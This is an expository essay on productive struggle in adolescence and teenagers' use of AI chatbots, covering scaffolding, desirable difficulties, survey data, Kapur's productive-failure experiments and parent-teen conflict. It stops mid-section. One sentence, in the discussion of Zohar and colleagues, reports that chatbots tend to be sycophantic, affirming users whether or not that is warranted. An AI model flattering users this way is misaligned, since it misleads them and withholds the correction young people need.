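# AI assistance and the developmental value of productive struggle in adolescence

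## What is productive struggle, and why ask about it for teenagers who use chatbots?

Productive struggle is effort on a task just beyond a person's current ability that leaves them more capable. The phrase comes from research on mathematics teaching, but teenagers learn other things the same way, such as how to make up after a quarrel, tolerate a bad mood or live with a decision that turned out badly. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, they have also been able to turn to a chatbot, a program that converses in ordinary language. It can write the essay, word the apology or choose an option in seconds, or it can explain, ask questions and give feedback while the teenager does the work. Parents, schools and the companies that build chatbots now face the practical question of which of these happens and how it affects a young person's ability to manage alone later.

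### Struggle, hardship and help

Suppose a thirteen-year-old who has always gone everywhere by car has to cross town by bus, with one change. She misreads the timetable, misses the connection, works out when the next bus leaves and arrives twenty minutes late. This is productive struggle, and the following week she makes the trip without a mistake. Now suppose that the timetable at the stop is two years out of date and her phone is dead. She waits two hours in the rain and learns that buses are unreliable. This is mere hardship. She suffers more but learns nothing she can use, because she can't tell from anything she tries what to do differently.

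Under this definition, we can judge whether a struggle was productive only afterward, so a parent watching a frustrated teenager cannot tell whether the effort will help. Research on productive failure, a method in which students attempt a problem before being taught the solution, tries to identify in advance the conditions that make struggle productive.

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky gave "just beyond present ability" a more exact meaning. His zone of proximal development is the distance between what a child can do alone and what the same child can do with guidance from an adult or a more capable peer. He imagined two ten-year-olds who both solve problems at the level of an eight-year-old when working alone. With help, one can solve problems meant for twelve-year-olds, and the other only those meant for nine-year-olds. An ordinary test would give both children the same score, but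 the first has a zone of four years and the second a zone of one.

In *The Role of Tutoring in Problem Solving* (1976), David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross studied how a tutor helped thirty children aged three to five build a pyramid of 21 interlocking wooden blocks, which was too hard for them to build alone. The tutor got each child interested, cut down the number of choices, kept the child's attention on the goal, pointed out pieces that did not match, kept frustration bearable and demonstrated a step when necessary. Wood, Bruner and Ross called this scaffolding, meaning help that lets learners do what they cannot yet do alone and that is adjusted to need and then withdrawn. The three-year-olds needed coaxing to stay with the task, while the five-year-olds mostly wanted the tutor to check what they had built. The study describes skilled help, but it had no comparison group, so it does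 not prove that such help works better than another kind. Its children were also a decade younger than most teenagers.

Later writers used the term "fading" for the planned withdrawal of help as the learner improves. A father scaffolding his daughter's bus trips might sit beside her on the first, sit a few rows behind her on the second, and stay at home by the phone for the third. Texting her "take the 14, then the 22" every week would also get her there on time, but it is answer-giving, which means supplying the finished solution, text or decision.

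She could also have an app plan the route. Psychologists call handing part of a mental task to a tool or another person cognitive offloading. It is generally harmless. An adult spending one day in a strange city, for example, has no reason to learn the bus network. Offloading becomes a problem when the person will need the skill without the tool, or when other skills develop from it. Many teenage uses of chatbots are hard to classify this way. McKenzie Craig, a 17-year-old in Massachusetts interviewed for NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), has a chatbot prioritize her tasks when they overwhelm her. She may be learning a method of planning from it or avoiding the need for one.

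To find out, someone would have to take the chatbot away for a week and see how she planned. Assisted performance is how well a person does while help is available, and unaided performance is how well they do once it is gone. Unaided performance is the usual test of learning, and one can improve while the other gets worse. Memory researchers use the term *desirable difficulties* for conditions that worsen performance during practice but improve retention, such as spreading practice out, mixing types of problem, or recalling an answer instead of rereading it. *The critical-thinking paradox in generative AI-integrated learning* applies this idea to chatbots: when a student asks for a summary or a solution, the software does the generating and organising that would have fixed the material in the student's memory.

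Learners are poor judges of whether this has happened to them. *A metacognitive approach to learning and performance in human-AI interaction* describes a "pitfall of fluency", in which students take a fluent answer as a sign that they understand the subject and, after enough such exchanges, mistake the tool's competence for their own. Both works are theoretical proposals, but they give a reason to distrust students' reports of how much a chatbot taught them.

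### What changes between 11 and 18

Teenagers face the same trade-off as adults when they use a chatbot, but the executive functions they would use to manage it are still developing. These mental controls behind planned behaviour include holding back an impulse (inhibition), switching between tasks or rules (shifting), and keeping information in mind while revising it (updating). *A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood* (Tervo-Clemmens, Calabro and colleagues, 2023) combined four datasets covering more than 10,000 people aged 8 to 35. It found much the same curve across 17 tasks, with fast improvement from about age 10 to 15 and adult levels by 18 to 20. The way these functions are organised also changes. *Developmental Changes in the Structure of Executive Function* followed Chinese adolescents between the ages of 10 and 18 and found that the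 three functions behaved as separate abilities from about 11 to 15, after which inhibition and shifting merged into one.

The same growth makes teenagers care more about other people's opinions. In the Center for the Developing Adolescent's recorded panel discussion *Adolescence, AI, and the Future of Authentic Human Connection* (2026), Nick Allen, a clinical psychologist at the University of Oregon, explained that once teenagers can reason about abstract and distant things, they can also reason about their own reputation and brood on it. Puberty meanwhile brings new kinds of relationship. Thao Ha of Arizona State University, who has filmed teenage couples talking about jealousy, said in the same discussion that some dismiss the subject, some make accusations and some talk it through. She said that practising such responses builds a repertoire they keep for life. These are judgements that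 experienced researchers gave in a panel discussion, and they carry less weight than published results.

Teenagers also want to run more of their own lives. Psychologists use "autonomy" to mean acting from one's own reasons and choices, with or without help. A sixteen-year-old who asks three people about a college course and then makes up her own mind is acting autonomously. Taylor, Barker and colleagues (2015), in *The longitudinal development of social and executive functions*, note that the move to independence makes particular demands on executive functions, which they had earlier found to be still developing in late adolescence. Their follow-up included only 58 people, aged 17 to 19.

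### Is adolescence a sensitive period for these skills?

Some researchers call adolescence a sensitive period, a time when certain kinds of experience shape the brain more than they would earlier or later. If the teenage years are a sensitive period for planning, self-control and dealing with other people, then practice that a teenager skips at 14 may be hard to make up at 25. Otherwise, skipping practice may only delay these skills.

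Scientists have firm evidence of sensitive periods for the senses and for language. *Mechanisms of learning and plasticity in childhood and adolescence*, an overview of recent research, describes a study by Pant and colleagues in which the effect of blindness on the brain depended on the age at which it began. The researchers compared people blind from birth, people who had lost their sight as adults, and sighted people in blindfolds. The visual cortex responded to sentences in both blind groups, but much more strongly in people blind from birth, and it responded to the complexity of the grammar only in that group.

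The case that struggle matters more in adolescence is less direct. Eveline Crone and Ronald Dahl, in *Understanding Adolescence as a Period of Social–Affective Engagement and Goal Flexibility* (2012), reviewed brain-imaging studies and found that how much adolescents engaged the prefrontal cortex depended a good deal on whether the task mattered to them, rather than simply increasing with age. Social stakes mattered more from puberty on. Crone and Dahl thought this flexibility was well suited to learning and exploring. Their review gives good reason to think that teenagers learn readily about what they care about, but it does not establish that a fourteen-year-old gains more than a twenty-four-year-old from the same practice.

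Bart Larsen and Beatriz Luna's *Adolescence as a Neurobiological Critical Period for the Development of Higher-Order Cognition* (2018) argues that adolescence is a critical period for higher-order cognition. The biological events that open and close sensitive periods in the sensory areas, especially the maturing of circuits that inhibit other neurons, also take place in the prefrontal cortex during adolescence. Much of the evidence comes from animals and postmortem human tissue. It makes a sensitive period plausible but doesn't show which experiences would affect development during it.

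The curve that Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues found fits this picture, and Luna is one of the authors. But a growth curve shows when an ability matures, not what makes it mature. Height follows a similar curve, though practice doesn't make teenagers taller. *The relationship between pubertal hormones and brain plasticity* is rightly cautious in saying that sensitive phases for cognitive development "may also occur" in later childhood and adolescence.

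A more direct test is to give people of different ages the same training. Lisa Knoll, Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and colleagues did this in *A Window of Opportunity for Cognitive Training in Adolescence* (2016), with 633 people aged 11 to 33 and up to 20 days of online practice. Training in abstract reasoning helped every age group, but older adolescents and adults gained more than younger adolescents. This result is evidence against the idea that the early teens are the best time to train such a skill, although twenty days of online exercises are very different from six years of essays and friendships.

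There is good evidence that executive functions improve steeply in the early teens, while social life gets harder. The idea that a developmental window then closes is a reasonable hypothesis with a mechanism behind it, but it has little direct evidence. The worry about chatbots does not depend on such a window. Schools teach algebra and essay-writing in these years and mostly do not return to them, so a student who reaches 18 without having learned to build an argument is at a disadvantage either way.

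### What teenagers use chatbots for: schoolwork

How often chatbots replace practice depends on what teenagers ask them to do. Surveys agree fairly well about their use for schoolwork. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted in September and October 2025. In that survey, 54% had used chatbots for help with schoolwork. 10% did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, 21% did some and 23% did a little.

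Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), a survey of 1,017 teenagers of the same ages in April and May 2026, reports a higher figure, with 70% using AI tools for schoolwork. "AI tools" includes more than chatbots, so growth doesn't account for the whole difference. Among those users, 63% did at least one of the following with an answer from the AI: 35% corrected or improved it, 31% reworded it to sound like themselves, and 25% handed it in as it was. The 25% who handed it in unchanged are about one in six of all the teenagers surveyed. AI also gave 77% of users help that stopped short of an answer, such as ideas for starting, a check on finished work or comments on a draft. Since 63% and 77% add up to 140%, at least 40% of users got both kinds of help.

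Help that stops short of an answer can also be harmful. Common Sense Media points out that getting started on something hard and thinking up ideas are skills, and that 45% of these users get help from AI at that stage. Of the same users, 38% thought they came up with fewer ideas of their own because AI was available, and 39% felt they were missing out on learning. Two thirds still believed AI helped them understand their work and did not just speed it up, but fluent answers can distort this kind of self-assessment.

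*How Teens Are Using AI* (Langreo and Baker, 2026), written for the newspaper Education Week, presents these results alongside a survey of 3,000 secondary students aged 13 to 18 by Britebound, a nonprofit that works on career preparation. In that survey, the most common school use of AI was finding answers to homework problems (61%), ahead of generating ideas (52%) and explaining difficult concepts (51%), while drafting papers was at 24%. Black teenagers, and public-school students whose parents had no four-year degree, were more likely to use AI for answers only. If answer-giving does weaken later skill, it will harm these groups more.

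Most of this help comes from general-purpose chatbots, which are built to answer almost any request rather than to teach. In the Common Sense Media survey, 68% of teenagers who used AI for schoolwork used tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini, and 14% used an AI tutor.

How quickly they turn to it is less clear, because survey results vary with the question. In the spring survey, only 10% of teenagers said they usually turn to an AI tool first when stuck, while a quarter said they try to work the problem out and 40% said they ask a teacher, parent or friend. But *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a Common Sense Media survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 conducted in March 2026, found that 38% of those aged 16 and 17 would ask a chatbot first for help with schoolwork. That question was about whom they would ask, not what they usually do, and the options were various people, a chatbot or no one.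 It seems that older teenagers often try by themselves first, and that many would rather ask a chatbot than a person when they do want help.

The March survey also touches on persistence, which means continuing with a hard task instead of skipping it or giving up. Among children who found it hard to keep working on something challenging, 55% used AI for schoolwork at least weekly, compared with 45% of the rest. Of those who used AI for homework, 16% had trouble starting or finishing it without AI, rising to 28% among daily users. A single survey cannot show whether children who give up easily turn to AI or AI makes giving up easier.

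### What teenagers use chatbots for: personal advice and emotional support

Estimates of personal use vary far more. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, asked 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 about mental health advice in November 2025. Education Week (2026) reports a survey by Thorn, a nonprofit concerned with children's safety online, that asked about "a sensitive or intimate topic". With the two larger surveys, the results line up like this:

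| Source | Ages | Use of AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | 13–17 | Emotional support or advice | 12% |
| McBain and colleagues | 12–21 | Mental health advice | 19% |
| Education Week, on Thorn's survey | 9–17 | Guidance on a sensitive or intimate topic | 29% |
| Common Sense Media | 9–17 | Discussing feelings or personal problems | 37% of AI users |
| Common Sense Media | 9–17 | Practising conversations or social skills | 40% of AI users |
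| Common Sense Media | 9–17 | Advice on decisions about the future | 49% of AI users |

The figures differ partly because they describe different groups. The March survey's 37% covers only children who used AI. Since 86% of the children surveyed did, that is about 32% of all children, still more than twice Pew's figure. Differences in question wording probably explain much of the remaining gap. A teenager who complains to ChatGPT about a friend has discussed a personal problem but may not think of it as emotional support.

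Children who use AI are more likely to bring it personal matters as they get older. Among users aged 9 to 12, 36% had asked for advice on decisions about their future, compared with 64% of those aged 16 and 17. The share who had discussed their feelings rose from 29% to 48%. But only 5% of children would go to a chatbot before anyone else with their feelings, and only 5% would do so with a decision about their future. Among children who rated their happiness at 6 or lower out of 10, 16% would go to a chatbot first with their feelings. Parents may not know about these conversations, since 63% of the young people in the survey by McBain and colleagues who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot had told no one.

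Higher figures come from a survey by the Jed Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity, but they don't represent the whole country because the students came from 21 schools and districts enrolled in the charity's own programmes. NPR reported in October 2026 that 90% of the 5,500 students surveyed had used a chatbot, and that nearly two thirds used one both for schoolwork and for company or in moments of stress. In July, the Jed Foundation (2026) had reported somewhat lower figures from the same research: four in five used some type of AI, and nearly three in five had used it when sad, stressed or lonely.

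A teenager can use the same chatbot to take on more work or to escape an uncomfortable feeling. Arjun Sharda, a 15-year-old in Texas, told NPR that he has chatbots write practice questions, which he then answers himself. Before one of his first chemistry tests, he also kept asking ChatGPT for reassurance that he would be OK and that his grades wouldn't be ruined.

### The argument against frictionless AI

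In *Against frictionless AI*, the psychologists Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026) state the general worry about that second kind of use. They define friction as the difficulty people meet while pursuing a goal, often together with frustration and correction from others. They argue that people need a moderate amount of it, because effort helps them remember material, value what they produce and feel competent. When a chatbot supplies the result, people miss those benefits. Zohar and colleagues expect a vicious circle, in which people who exert themselves less find effort less rewarding and so rely on AI more.

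They make the same argument about companionship. They compare loneliness to hunger, because it is painful and the pain motivates people to repair their friendships. A companion program that soothes the loneliness removes that motivation. It also removes correction, because chatbots tend to be sycophantic, meaning they affirm what users think or do whether or not it is warranted.

Zohar and colleagues consider the objection that washing machines and spellcheckers also save effort, and nobody misses the work they removed. They reply that AI takes over intellectual and creative work, whereas earlier machines took over physical or clerical work, and that AI removes far more effort, including useful difficulty as well as tedium. The first reply is weakened by the fact that pocket calculators also took over intellectual work. Schools responded by deciding when students could use calculators, and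 Zohar and colleagues cite that precedent when they discuss young people. They accept that friction can be excessive and that AI is valuable when it makes an overwhelming task manageable. They would not deny a companion program to an isolated widow of 85. They are concerned about people who have not yet built the skills that AI replaces. These include younger learners who need to reason and revise through the whole process before shortcuts can help them, and adolescents who are still learning to form friendships and romantic relationships.

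Zohar and colleagues present an argument, not a study, and its support is uneven. They draw a single bell-shaped curve for learning, meaning and motivation, with the best outcomes at moderate friction. The research they cite for that shape is about effort and meaning, and learning may follow a different curve. Their claim that people do worse once AI is taken away relies on one preprint about adults writing essays. Their passage on young people cites no research.

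## When does struggling with a problem teach, and when is it wasted effort?

Zohar and colleagues assume that people learn best with a moderate amount of friction. Classroom experiments suggest that other factors matter too. An hour of failed attempts can prepare a student for the next day's lesson, but it can teach her very little if no lesson follows. A problem that challenges one fourteen-year-old can leave another with no idea where to start. Some researchers have students attempt a new kind of problem before anyone explains it, while others insist on explaining first, and there is experimental support for both approaches.

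### Attempt first, lesson afterwards

Manu Kapur, a learning scientist at ETH Zurich, developed a teaching method called productive failure. Students first work on a problem that requires a concept they have not yet learned, and they almost never find the standard solution. The teacher then compares their attempts with one another and with the standard solution, and teaches the concept in the usual way.

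*Productive Failure* (Kapur and Roll, 2023) reproduces Kapur's task about three footballers. A club wants to hire the most consistent striker, and students get the number of goals each man scored in every season from 1988 to 2007. They must invent a formula for consistency that compares the players fairly. They are then taught the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely a set of numbers spreads around its average.

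Kapur chose the numbers so that the obvious answers fail. All three strikers average 14 goals a season, and each has a worst season of 9 and a best of 19. Neither the average nor the range can separate them, so students have to look at how the goals are distributed in between. A natural next idea is to measure how much a player's total changes from one season to the next. Working both measures out from the goals gives these figures:

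| Striker | Average goals | Worst and best season | Average change between seasons | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mike Arwen | 14 | 9 and 19 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| Dave Backhand | 14 | 9 and 19 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Ivan Right | 14 | 9 and 19 | 4.8 | 3.4 |

The season-to-season measure makes Mike look almost as erratic as Ivan. But if a student lists Mike's twenty totals from lowest to highest, his average change drops from 4.4 to 0.5, although he has scored the same goals. The measure depends on the order of the seasons, which a measure of spread shouldn't do. Another student might add up the differences between each season's total and the average. The positive and negative differences then cancel out, so the result is zero for all three players.

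The standard deviation avoids both problems. Take each season's distance from the average, square it so that none is negative, find the mean of the squares, and take the square root:

SD = √( Σ(x − x̄)² / n )

In this formula, x is the number of goals in one season, x̄ is the player's average, n is the number of seasons, and Σ means "add up over all seasons". By this measure, Dave is the most consistent player. A student who has already found that the distances from the average cancel out can see why the formula squares them, while a student who hasn't may see the squaring as just another step to memorise.

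Kapur tested this with 133 ninth-graders, aged 14 and 15, at a public school in Singapore, as described in *Learning from productive failure* (Kapur, 2015). Whole classes had four 50-minute lessons with the same teacher. In the productive-failure classes, students spent the first two lessons working on the strikers problem in groups of three, with no help on the content. In the third lesson, the teacher compared the solutions they had invented and explained the standard one. The fourth lesson was for practice. In the other classes, the teacher first explained the concept with worked examples, and students worked on the strikers problem in the third lesson, when they already knew the formula.

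The groups that tried the problem before being taught invented about six measures each, but none of them found the standard deviation. On a test the next day, they calculated it as well as the others, and were better at explaining why the formula is built as it is and at applying it to a related topic that nobody had taught them. Students who had invented more measures also learned more, though more able or motivated students may both invent more and learn more.

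*Classroom-based Experiments in Productive Failure* (Kapur and Bielaczyc, 2011) reports a smaller version of the experiment with 74 boys in two classes. One class tried the problem before learning the formula, and the other learned the formula first. Their calculation scores were nearly identical, at 8.70 and 8.69 out of 10. On judging faulty measures of spread, the class that tried first scored 6.12 and the class that learned the formula first scored 3.01, though the latter had solved more practice problems and done homework.

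The test may have favoured the inventors, who had just spent their lessons on faulty measures. To partly address this, Kapur and Bielaczyc's next experiment had one class invent measures as before, while another spent the same two lessons evaluating and ranking seven measures that earlier students had invented. The inventors were still better at judging faulty measures, scoring 4.77 to the other class's 3.44. Each of these experiments compared one class with another, so differences between the classes could explain some of the gap. But Kapur's *Productive Failure in Learning Math* reports two randomised studies with the same pattern, in which students who tried the problem before the lesson were similarly skilled at procedures and did better on understanding and transfer.

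Hints during the attempt did not add to the benefit. Kapur describes a comparison of three seventh-grade classes in which the class that got prompts and hints while inventing solutions learned less than the class left alone. In a similar study, Loibl and Rummel found that hints improved students' inventions but made no difference to their later test scores. Kapur suspects that students cannot use the guidance at that stage. He doesn't rule out every kind of help, and in his own studies teachers encouraged students to keep going.

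### What the pooled studies found

Researchers also use the standard deviation (SD) to compare results across studies. An effect of 0.36 SD means the average student in one group scored 0.36 standard deviations above the average student in the other. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large, although few educational programmes have effects near 0.8.

A 2021 meta-analysis by Tanmay Sinha and Kapur, summarised by Kapur and Roll, pooled 166 comparisons of trying problems first with getting instruction first, covering more than 12,000 participants. Trying first improved understanding and transfer by 0.36 SD (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51), enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 64th percentile. For procedures, such as carrying out a calculation, the difference was effectively zero (−0.03 SD).

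The benefit grew to as much as 0.58 SD when teachers followed Kapur's design closely. It was larger when students worked in groups, when the later lesson built on their solutions, and when the teacher discussed those solutions with them instead of lecturing. Kapur and Roll describe 0.58 SD as about three times the effect of a good teacher over a year. That comparison makes the method look better than it is, because it is much easier to raise scores on a one-topic test soon after the lessons than to increase what students learn in a year.

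The results favoured trying first from sixth grade on, but not in second to fifth grade, where the average effect was slightly negative (−0.09). Sinha and Kapur suggest that younger children may draw on knowledge that has little to do with the concept, or may not know how to check their attempts. The studies with younger children also followed the design less closely, so age may not be the whole explanation.

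Instruction first also had a small advantage for general skills such as designing a fair experiment. A child who wants to build the fastest toy car might change the wheels, the weight and the ramp all at once. If the car goes faster, she can't tell which change mattered, but she has no reason to think anything went wrong. With the strikers, by contrast, a student can see that a measure has failed.

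The 0.36 warrants some caution. Kapur invented the method he was assessing, and the search for studies began with papers that cited his own. About three quarters of the comparisons were in maths and physics, so they provide little evidence about essays or history. The randomised experiments had on average about a third of the design features that Sinha and Kapur looked for, while the comparisons without full randomisation had about three quarters. The evidence for the fullest versions of productive failure therefore comes from the weaker kind of study. The 0.36 is still safer than the "true" effect of 0.87 that Sinha and Kapur estimated after allowing for publication bias, because their technique relies on the statistically significant results, and publication bias normally makes effects look too large.

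### Practice that feels worse and works better

Productive failure concerns a student's first encounter with an idea, while most work on desirable difficulties concerns what she does afterwards to remember it. *A Special Issue Introduction*, an overview of cognitive psychology in education, explains three of these difficulties by how deeply they make a learner think about the material.

Retrieval practice means testing oneself instead of rereading. A student who shuts her chemistry book and writes out the reactions has to reconstruct them, not just recognise them on the page. Spacing means spreading study over several days, such as twenty minutes on each of three days instead of an hour on Sunday. By the second session the student has forgotten some of the material, so she has to think about it again.

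Interleaving means mixing different kinds of item. *Optimizing self-organized study orders* gives the example of medical students learning to recognise brain disorders from images. They can study several images of one disorder before moving to the next (AABBCC), or switch between disorders each time (ABCABC). Switching is harder and usually works better. In maths homework, a student working through a mixed page has to decide which method each problem needs, while on a page of twenty similar problems she can get the method from the heading.

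Students can't feel the benefit of productive struggle. *Metacognitive Management of Attention in Online Learning* explains this by distinguishing retrieval strength (how easily something comes to mind now) from storage strength (how durably a person has learned it). Rereading a chapter for the third time makes everything in it come to mind easily. Trying to recall it a week later is slow and full of gaps, so students conclude that they are learning badly. *Familiar Strategies Feel Fluent* reports that learners have repeatedly rated their own learning lower when they used the more effective methods, including retrieval practice and spacing.

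Young teenagers often misjudge which study methods work. In *Students' Perceptions of Effective Math Learning Strategies*, a study of seventh-graders, many students liked the idea of spaced practice, but nearly half didn't realise it works better. Most disliked interleaving and thought it ineffective, partly because mixed assignments seemed long and difficult. Students who judge a method by how well a study session felt will tend to pick the wrong one.

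Harder isn't always better, however. Robert Bjork, the psychologist who coined the term "desirable difficulties", stresses the word "desirable". In *Desirable Difficulties Perspective on Learning*, Bjork (2016) writes that asking learners to produce an answer helps them only if they have the knowledge and cues to succeed. For example, trying to recall a French word from Monday's lesson strengthens a student's memory of it, but a student who has never seen the word can't benefit in this way.

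Bjork's condition also applies to productive failure, even though hardly anyone solves the whole problem. Students who fail to find the standard deviation still succeed at smaller things, such as drawing graphs, counting the seasons in which a player hit his average, and noticing that the range is useless. Students who could not make any such partial attempts would get little from the exercise.

### The case for showing novices how

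John Sweller's cognitive load theory starts from the limits of working memory, which can hold only a few new things at a time. A novice solving an unfamiliar problem has to keep in mind the goal, the current step and several possible moves. She may stumble on the answer but have little attention left to learn the method. A worked example sets out the full solution step by step, so she doesn't have to search for it.

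In many experiments, novices who study worked examples usually do better on later tests than novices who solve the same problems without guidance, a result known as the worked-example effect. Psychologists have also found a generation effect, in which people who produce an answer themselves do better on a later test than people who read it. Chen (2016), in *When instructional guidance is needed*, proposes that the complexity of the material explains both. Cognitive load theorists measure complexity by element interactivity, the number of pieces a learner must consider together because each depends on the others. A student can learn ten vocabulary items one at a time, but to solve a pair of simultaneous equations she has to follow how a change in one line affects the next, so a worked example is more useful there.

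Complexity also depends on the learner. *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) reviews evidence that the best form of teaching changes as knowledge grows. Detailed guidance that helps a beginner can be useless or even harmful to a more advanced learner. Given such guidance, a student who can already solve linear equations has to read steps she doesn't need and match them to her own method, when she would learn more from a new problem. This expertise reversal effect is one reason to reduce help gradually as students learn.

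*Problem-solving or Explicit Instruction* directly compared teaching first with problem-solving first among Year 5 pupils learning about the energy efficiency of lights. In a randomised experiment with 64 pupils, those who had instruction first did better on problems like the ones in the lesson, but the order made no difference on transfer problems. In a second experiment, with 71 pupils and more complex material, those who had instruction first did better on both kinds of problem. These results count against productive failure as a general rule. But the pupils were still in primary school, at about the age where Sinha and Kapur also found no benefit from it, so the experiments don't settle what is best for a fifteen-year-old.

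Evidence from slightly older students does more to reconcile the two positions. Zhang and Sweller (2024), in *Instructional sequences in science teaching*, randomly assigned 85 middle-school students to investigate a science topic before or after explicit instruction. Students who knew less learned more when instruction came first, while students who knew more did better when they investigated first. The groups were small because students were divided by both order and knowledge. Still, the benefit of investigating first for some students is notable because Sweller is the leading critic of problem-solving without guidance.

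### What decides between them

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Kapur agrees that students rarely discover a concept on their own, and his method includes a full lesson on the standard solution. He objects that critics have mostly compared teaching with little or no teaching. Those comparisons can show that instruction matters, but not that it has to come first. Sweller has asked what a learner could gain from a long search that may produce a poor solution or none. Kapur answers that the search helps her learn more from the lesson that follows.

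They also disagree about who is a novice. Kapur's ninth-graders had never encountered standard deviation, but they knew about averages and graphs and had an idea of what a consistent player is. Kapur thinks advocates of direct instruction overlook this kind of knowledge because they look only for the textbook version. In a set of studies at three schools, he and Bielaczyc compared 75 students with strong maths results, 114 with middling results and 113 with weak ones. Trying first worked better at all three schools, and the weaker students were not as far behind in inventing solutions as their exam results would suggest. This doesn't have to conflict with Zhang and Sweller's finding, because a student with poor maths grades can still know enough about averages and football to make a start.

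Chen and Kalyuga (2019), reviewing studies of both orders, point to the complexity of the material, the type of knowledge and the learner's prior knowledge as likely reasons for the conflicting results. In practice, an attempt before instruction seems worthwhile when a student knows enough to begin, can learn from a partial attempt, and will have the solution explained afterwards. Unlike the strikers problem, balancing a redox equation is a poor first task for a student who has never heard of oxidation numbers. She can guess at coefficients, but she would learn almost nothing about the method from a wrong guess, so a worked example would be a better start.

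Kapur and Roll set similar requirements for a good task. Students should be able to make gradual progress without a flash of insight and judge their own attempts, and they should not have to spend much time on arithmetic. Kapur and Roll recommend the method for three to five big ideas a semester, not every lesson. It has no advantage for routine procedures, so a school would gain little by having students reinvent long division.

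Struggle needs an explanation afterwards to be productive, and this is the condition that homework is most likely to miss. A student who is stuck at ten at night on a problem that nobody will discuss the next day doesn't get that explanation. If she also can't tell what is wrong with her attempts, a good explanation that evening would probably help her more than another hour of trying. Researchers call the choice between giving help and holding it back the assistance dilemma.

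### The Bellwether report and its critic

A teacher has to make this choice for a whole class at once. *Productive Struggle* (Kulesa, Mission and colleagues, 2025), a report for the American education organisation Bellwether, describes three ninth-graders using the same AI writing tool. Mateo has ideas but can't get started, Jada turns the tool's suggestions into a story of her own, and Laila hands in polished text that she struggles to explain. The report considers when making work easier helps students learn more and when it does harm that is hard to see. Following Vygotsky, it recommends tasks that students can manage only with support, and argues that this kind of difficulty improves memory, attention, motivation and students' awareness of what they understand. Kulesa and colleagues hope that AI tools could adjust the difficulty for each student.

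In a review for the National Education Policy Center, Thomas Philip (2025), an education researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, objects that the report treats struggle as something that happens inside one student. He also objects to its assumption that a teacher or a program can easily find each student's right level of difficulty, which is more realistic in a laboratory than in a classroom. Whether a student keeps trying also depends on whose ideas the group takes seriously, who is seen as clever, and how the teacher handles a wrong answer. Philip also faults the report for relying heavily on blog posts, news articles and other reports, and for proposing no protections against known harms of AI.

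The research on productive failure partly supports Philip. In the meta-analysis, group work and discussion were associated with larger effects, and Kapur and Roll tell teachers to build a classroom culture in which any answer a student can explain is a good one. But Kapur also found the benefit in a randomised study where students worked alone, so group work can't be essential. Kulesa and colleagues do address social life, saying that the right amount of ease may depend on relationships and on whether students feel safe enough to take risks. However, they mostly leave the matter to a separate section, and Philip objects to that separation too.

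Philip's stronger criticism is that the report never defines learning. In Kapur's experiments, students who struggled first were no better at calculating a standard deviation but much better at explaining one. A school needs to know which of these it wants before it can decide how much struggle to ask for. Philip adds that the report seems to rely instead on test scores and students' own accounts, which he considers poor measures of deep understanding. He is too hard on tests, since Kapur's required students to find and repair the flaw in a bad formula, but his doubt about students' own accounts is fair, given how many seventh-graders wrongly thought that interleaving didn't work.

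## What do adolescents learn from conflict with parents and friends?

Kapur's ninth-graders heard a teacher explain the standard deviation after their own formulas had failed. A fifteen-year-old who argues with her father about a curfew has no teacher to explain the argument afterwards. She finds out whether he gives way, whether he is still angry the next morning, and perhaps what he was worried about. Many developmental psychologists think she can still learn a good deal from the argument, both about her father and about how to disagree with someone she must keep living with.

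Laursen and Hafen (2009), in *Future Directions in the Study of Close Relationships*, define conflict as disagreement expressed in opposing views or behaviour. The definition does not require anger or aggression, so two friends who calmly disagree about which film to see are in conflict. Laursen and Hafen review and accept both the evidence that conflict helps young people and the evidence that it harms them. In their view, the effect depends on how often people disagree, how they handle their disagreements and how good the relationship is otherwise.

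### How conflict changes between 11 and 18

*Parent-Child Communication During Adolescence*, by Branje, Laursen and Collins, describes a 1998 meta-analysis by Laursen, Coy and Collins that separated how often families quarrelled from how angry they were. Conflicts became less frequent from early to mid-adolescence, and less frequent again by late adolescence. The anger in them rose from early to mid-adolescence and then changed little. A family may therefore feel that things are getting worse while it is arguing less. These findings differ from the common belief that quarrels with parents increase in the early teens, peak in the middle teens and then decline.

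Branje's *Development of Parent–Adolescent Relationships* (2018) nevertheless describes conflicts as becoming more frequent in adolescence. Both accounts could be true if conflict jumps at the end of childhood and then declines. But the evidence for such a jump is thin. In *Parent-Child Relationships During Adolescence*, Laursen and Collins could point to only one survey comparing childhood, adolescence and early adulthood, in which young people reported the most conflict with parents in adolescence.

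Serious turmoil is unusual. Laursen and Collins estimate that it occurs in 5% to 15% of North American households with teenagers, often ones where relations were already difficult. Most disputes are about chores, clothes and other small matters, which the psychologist John Hill called "garbage and galoshes". Small disputes can still matter to the people in them. When researchers asked college students for three memories that had defined who they became, almost all the memories involving parents were of conflicts in their teens.

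Counts of quarrels depend on who reports them and how the question is worded. People report more conflict when asked about "disagreeing" than about "fighting". Mothers tend to underestimate how often they clash with their teenagers and overestimate how serious the clashes are, while teenagers' reports often match those of outside observers.

Teenagers settle disputes differently as they grow up. *The dimensionality of the Conflict Resolution Styles Inventory across age and relationships* reports that a meta-analysis of peer conflicts by Laursen, Finkelstein and Betts (2001) found that young people coerce each other less as they get older, and that by late adolescence they more often negotiate or disengage. Studies of parents and teenagers have found the same trend. In *Age and Gender Differences in Peer Conflict* (2006), researchers gave 120 fourth- and eighth-graders three imaginary quarrels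 to resolve. The eighth-graders favoured more cooperative and less aggressive solutions than the fourth-graders, although they reported having more conflicts. They may handle real quarrels less well than imaginary ones.

### Three ways a quarrel can end

Suppose two friends have agreed to share a room on a school trip, and one now wants to share with somebody else. They might negotiate and agree to swap rooms halfway through the week. One might coerce the other by threatening to reveal a secret. Or they might disengage and avoid each other until a teacher assigns the rooms.

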